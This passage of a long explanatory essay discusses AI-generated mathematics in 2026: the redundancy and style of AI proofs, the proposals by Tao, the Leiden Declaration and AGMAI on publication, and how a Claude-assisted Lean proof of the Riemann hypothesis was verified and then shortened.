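Aryal applied this to 96 randomly chosen Lean projects from the 524 in OpenAI's collection, and to Mathlib, the main library of formal mathematics, which hundreds of people write and review. He also included some human research projects, each aimed at a single result.

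| | OpenAI | Human research projects | Mathlib |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All proofs | 31% | 61% | 73% |
| Proofs that call no automation | 55% | 82% | 86% |

The second row matters because Lean has commands that carry out routine calculations automatically and generate long, repetitive stretches of proof that no author can tidy up. OpenAI's model uses these commands much more often than Mathlib's contributors do. Excluding these commands shrinks the gap but doesn't eliminate it. The human research projects are a fairer comparison than Mathlib, which contributors polish for years, but they come from only two efforts.

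The percentages make the problem sound bigger than it is. They measure how much of the possible saving the proofs achieve, and the possible saving is small. Aryal's averages imply that removing all the repetition and needless claims would shorten a typical OpenAI proof by about 10%, compared with about 2% for Mathlib. Cutting a tenth of the length would not make an unreadable proof readable. Some of the "needless" claims may even help readers, since a claim that the proof uses only once adds length but can show where the argument is going.

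The measure also misses the kind of compression that mathematicians value most. It detects a repeated piece only if the copies are identical, whereas a good lemma is usually a general statement that covers many different cases. It also applies to the code that Lean checks, which hardly anyone reads, so it reveals little about the manuscripts. *Lean Census* (2026) also found that AI-written proofs state more intermediate facts and run longer, but it found the same for one-off proofs by members of Mathlib's community. Some of the difference may come from writing a proof for a single purpose.

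### How AI and human proofs of Euclid differ

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, compared proofs of the same theorems. They had three language models prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*, the ancient Greek textbook of geometry and number theory. The models could cite only Euclid's starting assumptions, his definitions and earlier propositions. The researchers then compared what each proof cited with the citations in Thomas Heath's classic English translation. For two sets of citations X and Y, they used the Jaccard similarity:

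J = number of items in both X and Y / number of items in X or Y or both

Three runs of Claude Opus 4.6 had an average similarity of 0.68 with each other but only 0.37 with Heath. About 40% of the models' citations went to definitions and basic assumptions, compared with 13% of Heath's. The models tend to reconstruct an argument from basic facts where Euclid uses a later theorem that already contains it, a style the researchers call "building from the ground up".

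If the models rebuild known theorems from basics in research papers, the papers become harder to learn from, because experts read quickly by recognising those theorems. In the unit distance proof, the model used many primes where known results would have allowed a simpler route, which may be a related habit.

But part of the difference comes from how much detail the citations include. If Heath cites four propositions, and a model cites the same four plus four definitions that Heath takes for granted, their similarity is only 0.5, although the argument is identical. This seems to be common. In about 68% of cases, Opus followed the same path as the human proof but cited it at a different level of detail, and it took a different route in only about 27%. The researchers had also told the models to list everything they used, while Euclid wrote his proofs without that requirement.

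Style also varies between models. Of the 465 proofs, 34 by Claude Fable 5.1 and 161 by GPT-6 Astra took a different route from Heath's. Astra departed from Euclid most often but wrote the shortest AI proofs, averaging 375 words, compared with 702 for Fable and 314 for Heath. Li and colleagues did not test whether people found any of these proofs harder to follow, and ancient geometry may be a poor guide to research mathematics.

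### The quasi-Riemann paper

The most striking claim that a paper could be shorter concerns the headline result of the October release. The Riemann zeta function is a formula whose zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the zeros that matter have real part exactly 1/2. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* describes the October result that none of these zeros has a real part above 7/8. Earlier work had ruled out zeros only in a region that keeps narrowing higher up the plane. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich wrote that a person who had done this would have received an instant Fields Medal.

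The paper is 49 pages long, even after people edited it for readability, and a later version reportedly makes the argument in half a page. If that version is correct, most of the work of reading the longer one was avoidable. But a half-page proof of such a result has to rely on theorems that number theorists already know and newcomers would have to look up, so it may save newcomers little time.

Sawin simplified the unit distance proof only after reading the model's version. The first reader of each result still has to work through the long proof, and later readers save time only if that reader writes up a simpler version.

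## Mathematicians' proposals to hold AI results to the pace of human understanding

Mathematicians had argued for months about what to do with proofs that no person can explain before OpenAI released its manuscripts in October 2026. Terence Tao, a Fields Medal winner at UCLA, made the most detailed case for a rule in a talk at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July and an essay in August.

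### Five stages between a problem and a textbook

Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, assumes that AI systems will soon do a reasonable share of research tasks at a reasonable cost, and asks what mathematicians want from their work. Solving problems, building theories and training students used to go together, so mathematicians could treat progress on one as a sign of progress on the others. Tao expects these signs to become unreliable because of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." AI companies have financial reasons to make solved problems their target, and their systems are good at producing output that looks satisfactory.

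Tao therefore lists the stages a problem has to go through. Someone solves it, checks the solution and explains it clearly. Other mathematicians then accept the result and use it in their own work, and eventually someone builds it into the standard theory that students learn. Tao expects results to pile up before every stage after the first. The table illustrates this with invented numbers.

| Stage | Results it can handle per year | Yearly growth of the queue before it |
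| --- | --- | --- |
| Solving | 1,000 | – |
| Checking | 800 | 200 |
| Explaining | 300 | 500 |
| Acceptance | 100 | 200 |
| Standard theory | 20 | 80 |

If AI increases the number of results checked and explained to 1,000 a year, the queues for checking and explanation stop growing. The queue for acceptance then grows by 900 a year instead of 200, but still only 20 results a year enter the standard theory.

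AI can already solve some mathematical research problems cheaply. In the second round of First Proof, an independent test on ten unpublished research problems, experts accepted at least one AI solution for seven of them. Computing costs ranged from tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

The Erdős problems website has dozens of AI-generated proofs, and many are still waiting for an expert to volunteer to check them. Some of the people who submitted proofs say they aren't qualified to do it themselves. But software is speeding up the checking. The Indian Express reports that formalising Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic said that its model Claude had formalised a known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

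AI systems are less reliable at explaining. According to Tao, they write with nearly perfect spelling and grammar, but they often dwell on trivial steps and hurry past the new idea. They also tend to leave out the overview that would help a reader decide whether to keep reading. He expects them to improve considerably.

Tao doesn't expect the same of the last two stages. Authors can make a result easier to accept by describing their insights and false starts, but they can't make other people study it. Journals could use AI to screen out papers with missing references, but he doesn't believe they can do without human referees, who are unpaid and get little credit. To build a result into standard theory, mathematicians have to agree on its natural generality and find the right proof, which is often not the first one. Tao considers this the slowest and most valuable stage. Many applications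 become feasible only after it, and AI systems learned from the theories it produced.

His claim that tools can't speed up acceptance is partly true by definition, since he counts a result as accepted only when people accept it. A good AI tutor could still reduce the hours each person needs to understand a result, but it can't decide for experts which of a thousand results deserves their time.

### Why a polished proof can be hard to learn from

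Tao also warns that a proof can be "too slickly written". When people write proofs, they usually leave signs of where they struggled, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, and readers can use these to see where to slow down. An AI system may remove these signs along with the typos, so that hard and routine steps look equally easy. If Tao is right, training a model to write solutions that people can check quickly might make those solutions harder to learn from.

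His evidence is his own experience of struggling through Jean Bourgain's papers as a young man. He covered one of them with frustrated notes, and came to understand how Bourgain thought. Other readers may have given up. A model could also mark the difficult steps on request, although the steps that are difficult for a model may not be the ones that are difficult for a person.

Tao's argument relies on a view of proof from the mathematician William Thurston's 1994 paper *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*. Thurston judged mathematicians' work by whether it "enables people to understand and think more clearly and effectively about math", not by whether it filled a quota of theorems. By that measure, a failed attempt at a proof can achieve much more than a verified proof that nobody understands yet.

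Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, gives an example of a useful failure. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with cubes. The first five cubes are 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125, and the gaps between them are 7, 19, 37 and 61. The gaps between those are 12, 18 and 24, which increase by 6 each time. He found that taking repeated gaps between nth powers always leads to a constant. This didn't prove the theorem, but discovering the pattern himself later helped him understand polynomials much better.

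Even so, Gowers doesn't think every mathematician should put understanding first. Some solve problems in order to understand mathematics, while others seek understanding in order to solve problems. He thinks the subject has benefited from having both.

### What each proposal would hold back

Tao suggests that mathematicians should not publish a result unless they can show they could give a clear, expert-level talk on it, with proper credit to earlier work. He would call a proof that no human can explain incomplete, even if a proof assistant has verified it.

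This tests the authors rather than the paper. In September Tristan Buckmaster apologised for the writing in his AI-assisted papers on fluid flow and, as Mint reports, called one "AI slop". But his telephone call with Tao suggests he might well pass. Someone who submits a lucid AI-written paper but can't answer questions about it would fail. The questions matter because anyone can rehearse a talk that an AI system wrote. People can also sincerely misjudge what they have understood, as the students in the Turkish tutoring trial did.

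The Leiden Declaration of June 2026 is broader but less strict. The Indian Express reports that 16 researchers drafted it over eight months and that the International Mathematical Union endorsed it. Its 23 recommendations include disclosing the use of AI, crediting the people whose ideas it draws on, and taking responsibility for correctness. An author could accept that responsibility after Lean verifies the proof, without understanding it.

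In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (11 September 2026), Tao and 24 other Fields medallists objected to companies using open problems as a benchmark. They warned that producing true-or-false answers ever faster "could destroy fertile ground", and that ideas conceived by AI would never become "fully alive" without mathematicians willing to develop them. The letter is an appeal and contains no specific rule.

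OpenAI responded by approaching several mathematicians about an advisory board. They instead formed an independent, unpaid group of nine, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Gowers joined it, although he had not signed the letter. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) opens with a request that companies stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. The group had received more than 600 survey replies and says a clear plurality of respondents supported its recommendations.

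AGMAI's request would reduce the number of new results more than any of the other proposals, but a company could also meet it by giving everyone access to the model, which might increase the number instead. Vamsi Pritham Pingali, a mathematician in Bengaluru, told The Indian Express that "the journal economy will collapse" if a model as capable as a Fields medallist becomes available for $100 a month.

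The group also does not want companies to hold back results they already have. Elbadil's *معايير الرياضيات تتجاوز حلول الذكاء الاصطناعي الحالية* lists immediate publication among its principles. OpenAI said in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, dated 21 September, that its model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems. Until it published the details, anyone working on an open problem had to wonder whether OpenAI already had the answer. Releasing finished results slowly, to match the pace of human understanding, would prolong that uncertainty.

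Members of the Association for Human Mathematics, a professional body based in the United States, pledge not to work with commercial AI companies or publish AI-generated mathematical writing. Some also give up AI in all their research.

| Proposal | What it would hold back | Who would have to comply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tao's talk test | Publication of results that their authors can't explain | Authors, editors and referees |
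| Leiden Declaration | Papers that hide the use of AI or fail to give credit | Mathematicians, their organisations, funders and policymakers |
| September letter | Nothing specific | Nobody in particular |
| AGMAI's request | Work on advanced problems with private models | AI companies |
| Association for Human Mathematics pledges | Work for AI companies and AI-written mathematics | Members |

Tao's test and the Leiden recommendations mainly slow the recognition of AI proofs. A company could follow both and still generate as many proofs as before, as long as it didn't publish the ones nobody could explain.

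### What journals and companies have adopted

Existing publication rules mostly cover disclosure and responsibility. According to the Leiden Declaration, many journals, publishers and professional organisations have guidelines on disclosing AI use. In 2023 arXiv, the site where mathematicians post papers before peer review, ruled that an AI tool can't be an author and that everyone who signs a paper is responsible for all of it. Neither of these rules requires authors to understand a proof as well as they would need to for Tao's talk.

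OpenAI has adopted some of the advice on presentation. It published some of the model's reasoning, promised to pay for conferences, and set up procedures for correcting and citing the October manuscripts. Elbadil reports that AGMAI had proposed funding mathematicians to explain the results. OpenAI did not provide the machine-readable links that experts had requested between each written argument and its formal version. In September the company withdrew its sponsorship of a mathematics event at Caltech after researchers there objected.

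It kept testing advanced problems on a private model. It also can't have applied anything like Tao's test to all 722 manuscripts in the few weeks it took to produce and release them.

### Whether mathematicians can bind a company with its own website

A company can publish its work on its own site without a journal's approval. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations made headlines without peer review. Mint reports that the week of work behind it would have cost $22.5 million at the company's public prices. A company that spends so much probably wants publicity, or evidence of what its model can do, more than a journal article.

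Mathematicians control their own labour. The Association for Human Mathematics had 752 members when, according to The Indian Express, it urged colleagues to stop working with OpenAI in October. It now has more than 1,000, about one for every eight people who signed the September letter. Signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up income or a useful tool.

A boycott might not slow production much, because OpenAI says that nearly every October paper came from a single prompt. If mathematicians refuse to help explain AI-written proofs, the backlog could also get worse, because fewer people would understand the proofs while the model kept producing more.

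A promise by American companies also wouldn't bind anyone else. On 11 October, eight Chinese institutions launched an alliance that aims to bring together over 1,000 scientists to work on AI models for mathematics. Restrictions on all AI development would cover more than rules about publishing proofs, but the arguments for them are mainly about safety.

Tao has also proposed a way to protect human mathematics without relying on companies to hold back. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero* reports that in March he compared AI to cars on narrow streets built for people and horses. Mathematicians could build separate libraries of rough machine proofs instead of forcing them into journals, and refine the best ones by hand. A verified result that fails the talk test could wait there for others to look up and use. This is close to Heidari and Mohseni's proposal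 to record such results as verified and not yet understood. Separate libraries would keep machine proofs from overwhelming journals and referees, but they would not reduce the backlog of results that people have yet to understand.

### What is lost while a useful result waits

Suppose an application needs ten new theorems, each building on the last, and people take six months to understand each one. A rule that nobody may use a theorem until someone understands it would delay the application by five years. If people could use theorems as soon as they were verified, the application would avoid that delay, and people could still learn the theorems over the same five years.

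Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, defends the second approach in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He points out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they don't fully understand and argues that verified machine proofs simply add to their tools.

Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, replies that usefulness can't be separated from understanding. He argues that people who lack crucial understanding can't work out what they need to know, so they can't simply ask a machine for answers. This is a strong objection to abandoning understanding altogether, but a weaker one to using a particular verified theorem, because an engineer with a well-posed question may need only the answer.

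The October results offer little evidence that waiting would have been harmful. thezvi lists possible uses in fusion research, body scanners and safety checks for self-driving cars, but an AI system suggested them. The new methods for multiplying matrices and whole numbers are not yet practical, and it is too early to know how useful the other results will be. Results in medicine or engineering could be far more urgent.

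Publishing quickly has drawbacks too. Mint's *Learning on the job is crucial for certain professions* reports that Stadlmann, a young mathematician, published a proof about the gaps between prime numbers, and within days several AI companies announced numerically stronger results. Tao was relieved that she had published before the problem was "contaminated". In an October lecture at Caltech, he compared open problems to lighthouses, which help people explore, and warned that reaching them too quickly could cut that exploration short.

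But people can still learn from working on a problem that has already been solved. Leonhard Euler had solved the case of cubes more than 200 years before Gowers tried it, and Gowers learned from the attempt because he didn't know about Euler's proof. Professionals can't easily ignore the literature, and they usually get little credit for solving a problem again. Some of the harm to young researchers therefore comes from how mathematicians reward one another, which they could change without any company's consent.

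### Whether either side uses understanding as a pretext

Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods* raises the question of whether mathematicians are defending their own interests out of fear. Nguyen, who has his own interest as an AI company employee, notes that AI disrupts a system that gives prizes and prestige to whoever solves a difficult problem first.

Mathematicians have made similar criticisms. M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, agrees that mathematics is about understanding, but finds it strange to build institutions that reward output and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. In *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, Pachter (2026) accepts that the companies' goals conflict with understanding, but says the profession's own goals do too, since it has not cared for its students and ideas as the letter describes.

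These criticisms show that mathematicians haven't always lived up to their stated aim, but not that the aim is insincere. Tao accepts much of the criticism and wants the profession to give less credit for being first and more for explaining, refereeing and writing up results. That would lower the value of the kind of achievement that made many of the letter's signatories famous, which is some evidence that they are not just protecting their status.

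The charge would be more convincing if mathematicians demanded more understanding of AI-written proofs than of human ones. Moradifam (2026), in *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI*, points out that they accept the classification of finite simple groups without expecting any one person to hold the entire proof in mind. Specialists can explain parts of that proof and its overall strategy, whereas nobody may be able to explain any of a new machine proof. A fair talk test would therefore let a team divide the explanation, and would apply equally to papers written without AI.

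Critics say OpenAI cites mathematicians' advice without changing its practices. Woit's *Slopocalypse* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that it had drawn on AGMAI's recommendations "to inform how we release these results", and points out that the group had asked OpenAI to stop testing such problems on private models. The Association for Human Mathematics made the same complaint.

OpenAI's statement concerns how it released the results, not whether it should have produced them. El Comercio's *OpenAI reúne a un grupo de matemáticos de élite tras la polémica* reports that the group could give unsolicited advice but would not advise on the pace of OpenAI's internal progress. OpenAI therefore did not break a promise to slow down. But a reader who learns that it consulted nine eminent mathematicians could easily assume that they approved of what it did.

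Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, wrote that it would be naive to expect companies not to spin the group's words, and that they could ignore its advice. He joined anyway, partly because refusing would have let OpenAI portray mathematicians as out of touch. One reader replied that the company could easily have hired mathematicians if it had cared about academic standards.

After the October release, AGMAI left it to the mathematical community to judge how well OpenAI had followed its recommendations. Woit objects that AGMAI is in the best position to judge. AGMAI could publish its recommendations and mark which ones OpenAI has followed. A year after the release, it could also sample the 372 families and count how many of those someone outside OpenAI can explain in a talk.

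## The Riemann hypothesis proof that was verified before anyone understood it

On 20 November 2026, six weeks after OpenAI's October release, Levent Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he could not fully explain. Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, had worked with the company's AI model, Claude. Independent groups confirmed within a day that the proof was correct. Under Tao's proposed rule, which asks authors to give a clear expert-level talk, the proof would still have counted as incomplete.

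### What the hypothesis claims about primes

For a complex number s with real part above 1, the zeta function is the sum ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … Mathematicians extend it in the only natural way to every other complex number except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many less obvious points. The Riemann hypothesis is that all these other zeros have real part 1/2. According to *The Riemann Hypothesis and Prime Numbers* (2026), an online database lists more than 103 billion of them, all with real part 1/2.

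The zeros matter because they control the error in a standard formula for counting primes. There are 78,498 primes up to a million, and the formula predicts about 78,627, which is 129 too many (Datta, 2026, *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*). Up to a trillion, the formula predicts about 37.6 billion and is off by 38,262 (Freedom Bunker, 2026, *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?*).

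Each of the less obvious zeros adds a wave to this error, and a zero with real part β adds a wave that grows roughly like x^β. If every β is 1/2, the error grows only slightly faster than √x. Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976 that the hypothesis would keep the error, for every x from 2,657 upwards, below:

√x · ln x / (8π)

The limit is about 550 for a million and 1.1 million for a trillion, so the known errors are well inside it. OpenAI's October result had capped the real parts at 7/8. For x = 10¹⁰⁰, ignoring smaller factors, that cap allows an error of 10^87.5, whereas the hypothesis allows 10⁵⁰.

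Checking more zeros could never have settled the question. The formula overestimates the number of primes in every large range anyone has counted, but John Littlewood proved in 1914 that it underestimates the number infinitely often.

### What Alpöge released

Alpöge posted a four-page note and the proof as Lean code, but no paper. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) puts the code at 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. The code also proves the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function and describe how primes are distributed among the remainders left when they are divided by a fixed number.

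Long extracts from the note appear in a post by thezvi, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge wrote that he had combined two ideas that worked in a simpler setting and steered Claude towards the corresponding situation for the real problem, and that then "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." The work took about six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that Alpöge acknowledged he had limited mastery of some of the mathematics, particularly the theory of higher-rank automorphic forms.

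A footnote claimed that his attempt to write the argument out in prose had passed 250,000 pages. Many people took this literally, and Business Standard reports that he later apologised and explained that it was a joke. He also conceded that the code was messy: "The Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles." The code, however, would fill almost 350,000 pages at 50 lines a page.

### What the checkers confirmed

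The people checking the proof first had to make sure that it proved the right theorem. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had already described a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib. In ordinary notation, it reads:

for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1 and s is not −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2.

A small error in such a statement can make it worthless. For example, if the statement covered only numbers with real part above 1, it would be trivially true because the zeta function has no zeros there. Mathlib's contributors settled the wording before anyone had a proof, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have adjusted it to suit the argument. According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches Mathlib's statement.

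The checkers also looked for hidden assumptions. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) explains that an author who hasn't proved a step in Lean can write "sorry" and continue. No reader would find one "sorry" among 17 million lines, but Lean can list every assumption a theorem depends on, including any such gap. Andrew Sutherland of MIT found only Lean's three standard axioms. These let a proof treat equivalent statements as equal, choose an object from any nonempty collection, and treat related objects as one when grouping them.

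Finally, Sutherland checked the steps. Lean compiled all 175,187 files without errors. Two separately written checkers also accepted the proof, nanoda in about 28 minutes and con-leche in just over three. A third, lean4lean, accepted every file, though Sutherland had to raise its limit on computing steps for five of them. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). On 21 November, the Mathlib Initiative and the non-profit that develops Lean jointly declared full confidence in the proof.

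### What a successful check leaves open

Proof assistants have made mistakes. Earlier in 2026, a bug caused Lean to accept a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers. The disproof failed once the developers had fixed the bug. Understanding AI notes that Alpöge's proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs. The Czech blogger Mirek Olšák adds in *Riemannova hypotéza padla* that correctness proofs exist for some of the checkers.

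If three checkers each had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of accepting a false proof, all three would accept it once in a billion cases. Programs that follow the same logical rules could share a flaw, so the true risk may be greater. It is still probably much smaller than the risk that human referees would miss an error in a proof of this size.

A later result shows why the list of assumptions matters. On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to other number systems. Root.cz reports that the company's code compiles but relies on three declared assumptions that stand in for published theorems. Someone still has to confirm that the assumptions match those theorems, so the extension doesn't yet have the same standing as Alpöge's proof.

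A flawless check also doesn't show which steps are essential, which ideas are new, or why the theorem is true. The checker tests only whether each step is valid, and unnecessary steps can be valid too.

### The idea behind the proof

Alpöge describes his argument as a descendant of one by Sergei Stepanov. It dealt with a version of the hypothesis for equations over finite number systems, where the aim is to limit the number N of solutions. Stepanov built a polynomial that is zero at every solution, and zero repeatedly, in the way that (x − 3)⁵ is zero five times at x = 3. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repetitions. If it has m at each solution, then:

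m · N ≤ D, so N ≤ D/m

A polynomial of degree 1,000 with 20 repetitions at each solution therefore proves that there are at most 50 solutions.

Whole numbers have no direct equivalent of a repeated zero, so the new proof uses divisibility. A nonzero whole number divisible by 2²⁰ must be at least 2²⁰, or about a million. The proof constructs objects that must be divisible by high powers of certain primes but cannot be very large. If the number of primes differed too much from the expected number, these two requirements would contradict each other.

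The divisibility comes from theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. The proof applies a chain of m of them. Each lift contributes an amount proportional to R, the error in a weighted count of primes up to X, but longer chains also make other errors larger. In a toy version that leaves out all smaller factors, suppose these other errors total X + m². Then:

m · R ≤ X + m², so R ≤ X/m + m

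For X = 1,000,000, a chain of either 10 or 100,000 lifts limits R to 100,010, while a chain of 1,000 limits it to 2,000. The best length is √X, which gives a limit of 2√X. The Riemann hypothesis requires an error of about that size. Alpöge credits Claude with suggesting this length, and he expected the suggestion to astonish other mathematicians.

A reader can follow this outline in a few minutes, but it leaves out most of the work. The hard part is proving that the errors stay within such limits. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, reacting to an AI-led breakdown of the code, wrote that it basically contains all the number theory of the last 50 years.

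### From 17 million lines to six pages

Luke Sernau of Anthropic, his colleagues and Claude released a shorter formal proof on 25 November. Root.cz reports that it has about 76,000 lines, 99.6% fewer than the original, and that it keeps the original's five main statements and passed independent checks. They also produced an easier-to-read version of about 300,000 lines, four times as long, so the shortest proof isn't necessarily the best explanation.

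The checkers made such drastic cutting safe. Anyone who deletes half of an ordinary proof has to persuade readers that the rest still works, but Sernau's team could check each new version with Lean. A verified proof is therefore a good starting point for compression, even when nobody understands all of it.

Rubinstein explained the basic argument in 15 steps. Two book-length accounts in ordinary mathematical language also connect the written argument to the formal proof. A project called rh-lean-roadmap published one, which is 1,687 pages long, and the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki prepared the other, which is 1,155 pages long.

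On 2 December, Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, posted a six-page note, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*. MeteoWeb (2026) describes its main result, the "fourth-power criterion". Holtz samples a weighted sum over certain primes only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on. She multiplies the sample at each j⁴ by 4j³, roughly the distance to the next fourth power, and adds the products. The Riemann hypothesis follows if this total grows no faster than about T², where T⁴ is the last point sampled. T² is the square root of T⁴, so the bound has the familiar exponent of 1/2.

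This is because a zero with real part above 1/2 would make the total swing upwards again and again until it broke the limit. Holtz proves this using only results published before 20 November. She does not prove that the total stays within the limit, which is the hardest part of the argument and still depends on the 17 million lines of the Lean proof. Her six pages explain one part fully and show exactly what the rest has to establish.

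AI systems did much of this explaining as well.

| Document | Length | Part played by AI | Independent checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alpöge's proof | 17.4 million lines | Claude supplied central ideas and helped write the code | Several proof checkers |
| Sernau's shorter proof | 76,000 lines | Claude helped write it | Proof checkers |
| Rubinstein's guide | 15 steps | None reported | None reported |
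| rh-lean-roadmap | 1,687 pages | Substantial | No full review by people |
| Naskręcki's account | 1,155 pages | Substantial | No full review by people |
| Holtz's note | 6 pages | ChatGPT helped write it | None reported |

The strongest checks apply to the texts people are least likely to read. Lean can't test whether a paragraph of English correctly describes the code beside it, and Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen had already found mismatches of this kind in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper. Until specialists have worked through the long accounts, those accounts are weak evidence that anyone understands the proof. If publishing them were enough to show understanding, a proof could meet the learnability requirement without anyone understanding it.

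Holtz's note is different because a number theorist can check all six pages in the usual way. Help from ChatGPT doesn't make an argument harder to understand if the author and her readers can explain it without the program.

### Masullo's 940-page draft

Alessandro Maria Masullo had been working without AI on the generalised Riemann hypothesis for nearly 12 years. Within hours of Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Masullo's unfinished 940-page manuscript on his blog. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok*, Masullo had planned another year of revision. His former supervisor, Brian Conrad, said that staying silent would have strengthened the belief that human creativity now requires AI.

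The manuscript aims to prove its result for a larger family of functions than Alpöge did. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in the argument, but he took no position on whether the strategy was sound. On page 522, Masullo had left himself a note to state and prove the main theorems about where the zeros lie. HK01's *黎曼猜想迎突破 Anthropic專家稱憑AI破解 史丹福學者另拋證明* reports that Conrad found the approach credible but said it needed extensive revision.

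Masullo's draft is therefore not yet a proof, though he can explain what he is trying to do and why. If he or others repair it, mathematicians will have a second proof of the theorem, developed by a person who spent years thinking about it. If they can't, parts of the draft may still be useful, as Gowers's childhood attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem was to him.

The episode also shows that fast machine results can harm people in ways that the size of a backlog doesn't measure. Masullo lost a year in which he could have corrected the draft privately, and other people with long projects may now publish early or give up.

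### The four-colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture

Mathematicians have previously accepted proofs that no person could check by hand. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken assumed that some map needs five colours and considered the smallest one. They showed that it must contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. A computer then confirmed that if a map contains any of these arrangements, a four-colouring of a smaller map would yield one for the whole map, so none of them can occur in the smallest map that needs five colours.

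Some mathematicians were unhappy with this. Four others reduced the list to 633 arrangements in the 1990s, and Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof in the proof assistant Coq in 2005. Nobody has found a generally accepted proof that avoids the computer.

Thomas Hales announced his proof of the Kepler conjecture in 1998. Twelve referees spent years on it and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct, but could not check all the computer calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics* published the proof in 2005. In 2014, Hales's team finished a formal version, which a computer checked, removing the doubt that the referees had left.

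These precedents support accepting a theorem because a computer has checked its proof. But people devised the strategies for both earlier proofs, whereas Claude supplied some of the main ideas in Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

The other difference makes the Riemann proof look more learnable than the four-colour proof. The four-colour proof's list of 633 arrangements may have no simpler explanation. Alpöge's proof is built mainly from theories that number theorists already teach and use, so people have more to build an explanation from. The four-colour proof may be closer to the limit of what people can understand, even though they have understood its strategy for 50 years.

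The pace of compression is less informative, because much of the original Riemann code was unnecessary and removing it was easier than finding a shorter argument. That code shrank by a factor of 229 in five days, while the list of arrangements shrank by a factor of about three in 20 years.

### Unread, badly explained or unreadable in a lifetime

People may not understand a proof because nobody has read it, because its author explained it badly, or because it is too long for anyone to finish in a lifetime. Time will solve the first problem, and a better writer can help with the second. Only a proof with no possible version short enough to read in a lifetime limits what people can learn.

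In 1799 Paolo Ruffini published a 500-page argument that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves fifth-degree equations. Most mathematicians ignored it, and it had a gap. Niels Henrik Abel proved the theorem in six pages in 1824. Anyone who judged the theorem by Ruffini's version would have greatly overestimated how hard it was to learn.

The table applies this to the Riemann proof, assuming a reader who works 1,900 hours a year and takes one minute per line of Lean and two hours per page of ordinary mathematics.

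| Version | Length | Working years for one reader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alpöge's code | 17.4 million lines | 152 |
| Sernau's version for readers | 300,000 lines | 2.6 |
| Sernau's shortest version | 76,000 lines | 0.7 |
| rh-lean-roadmap | 1,687 pages | 1.8 |
| Naskręcki's account | 1,155 pages | 1.2 |

On these assumptions, a 40-year career would leave less than 16 seconds per line, too little for anyone to read the original code that Alpöge released. Five days later, there was a shorter version that a person could read in months. The proof can therefore be read, but at the moment it is mostly unread and badly explained.

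The figures for the shorter versions are probably too low. A compressed line takes longer to understand, and at ten minutes a line, the shortest version would take almost seven years. Readers also have to know the theories the proof uses, and few people, if any, have mastered them all. Specialists can divide the work, as they did for the classification of finite simple groups, but someone then has to understand how the parts fit together.

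An earlier result gives some reason for optimism. In August 2026, Alpöge and a colleague, Furman, used Claude to show that slightly more than two thirds of the zeros have real part 1/2, up from slightly more than 5/12. By November, Ye (2026) had given a new proof in *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line*, based on older papers by Bombieri and by Murty and Zaharescu. Both main tools were more than 20 years old, and Ye asks whether people could have combined them 26 years before Claude did. A person turned this AI result into familiar mathematics within three months, though it was much smaller than the full hypothesis.

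### Whether to accept a proof nobody understands

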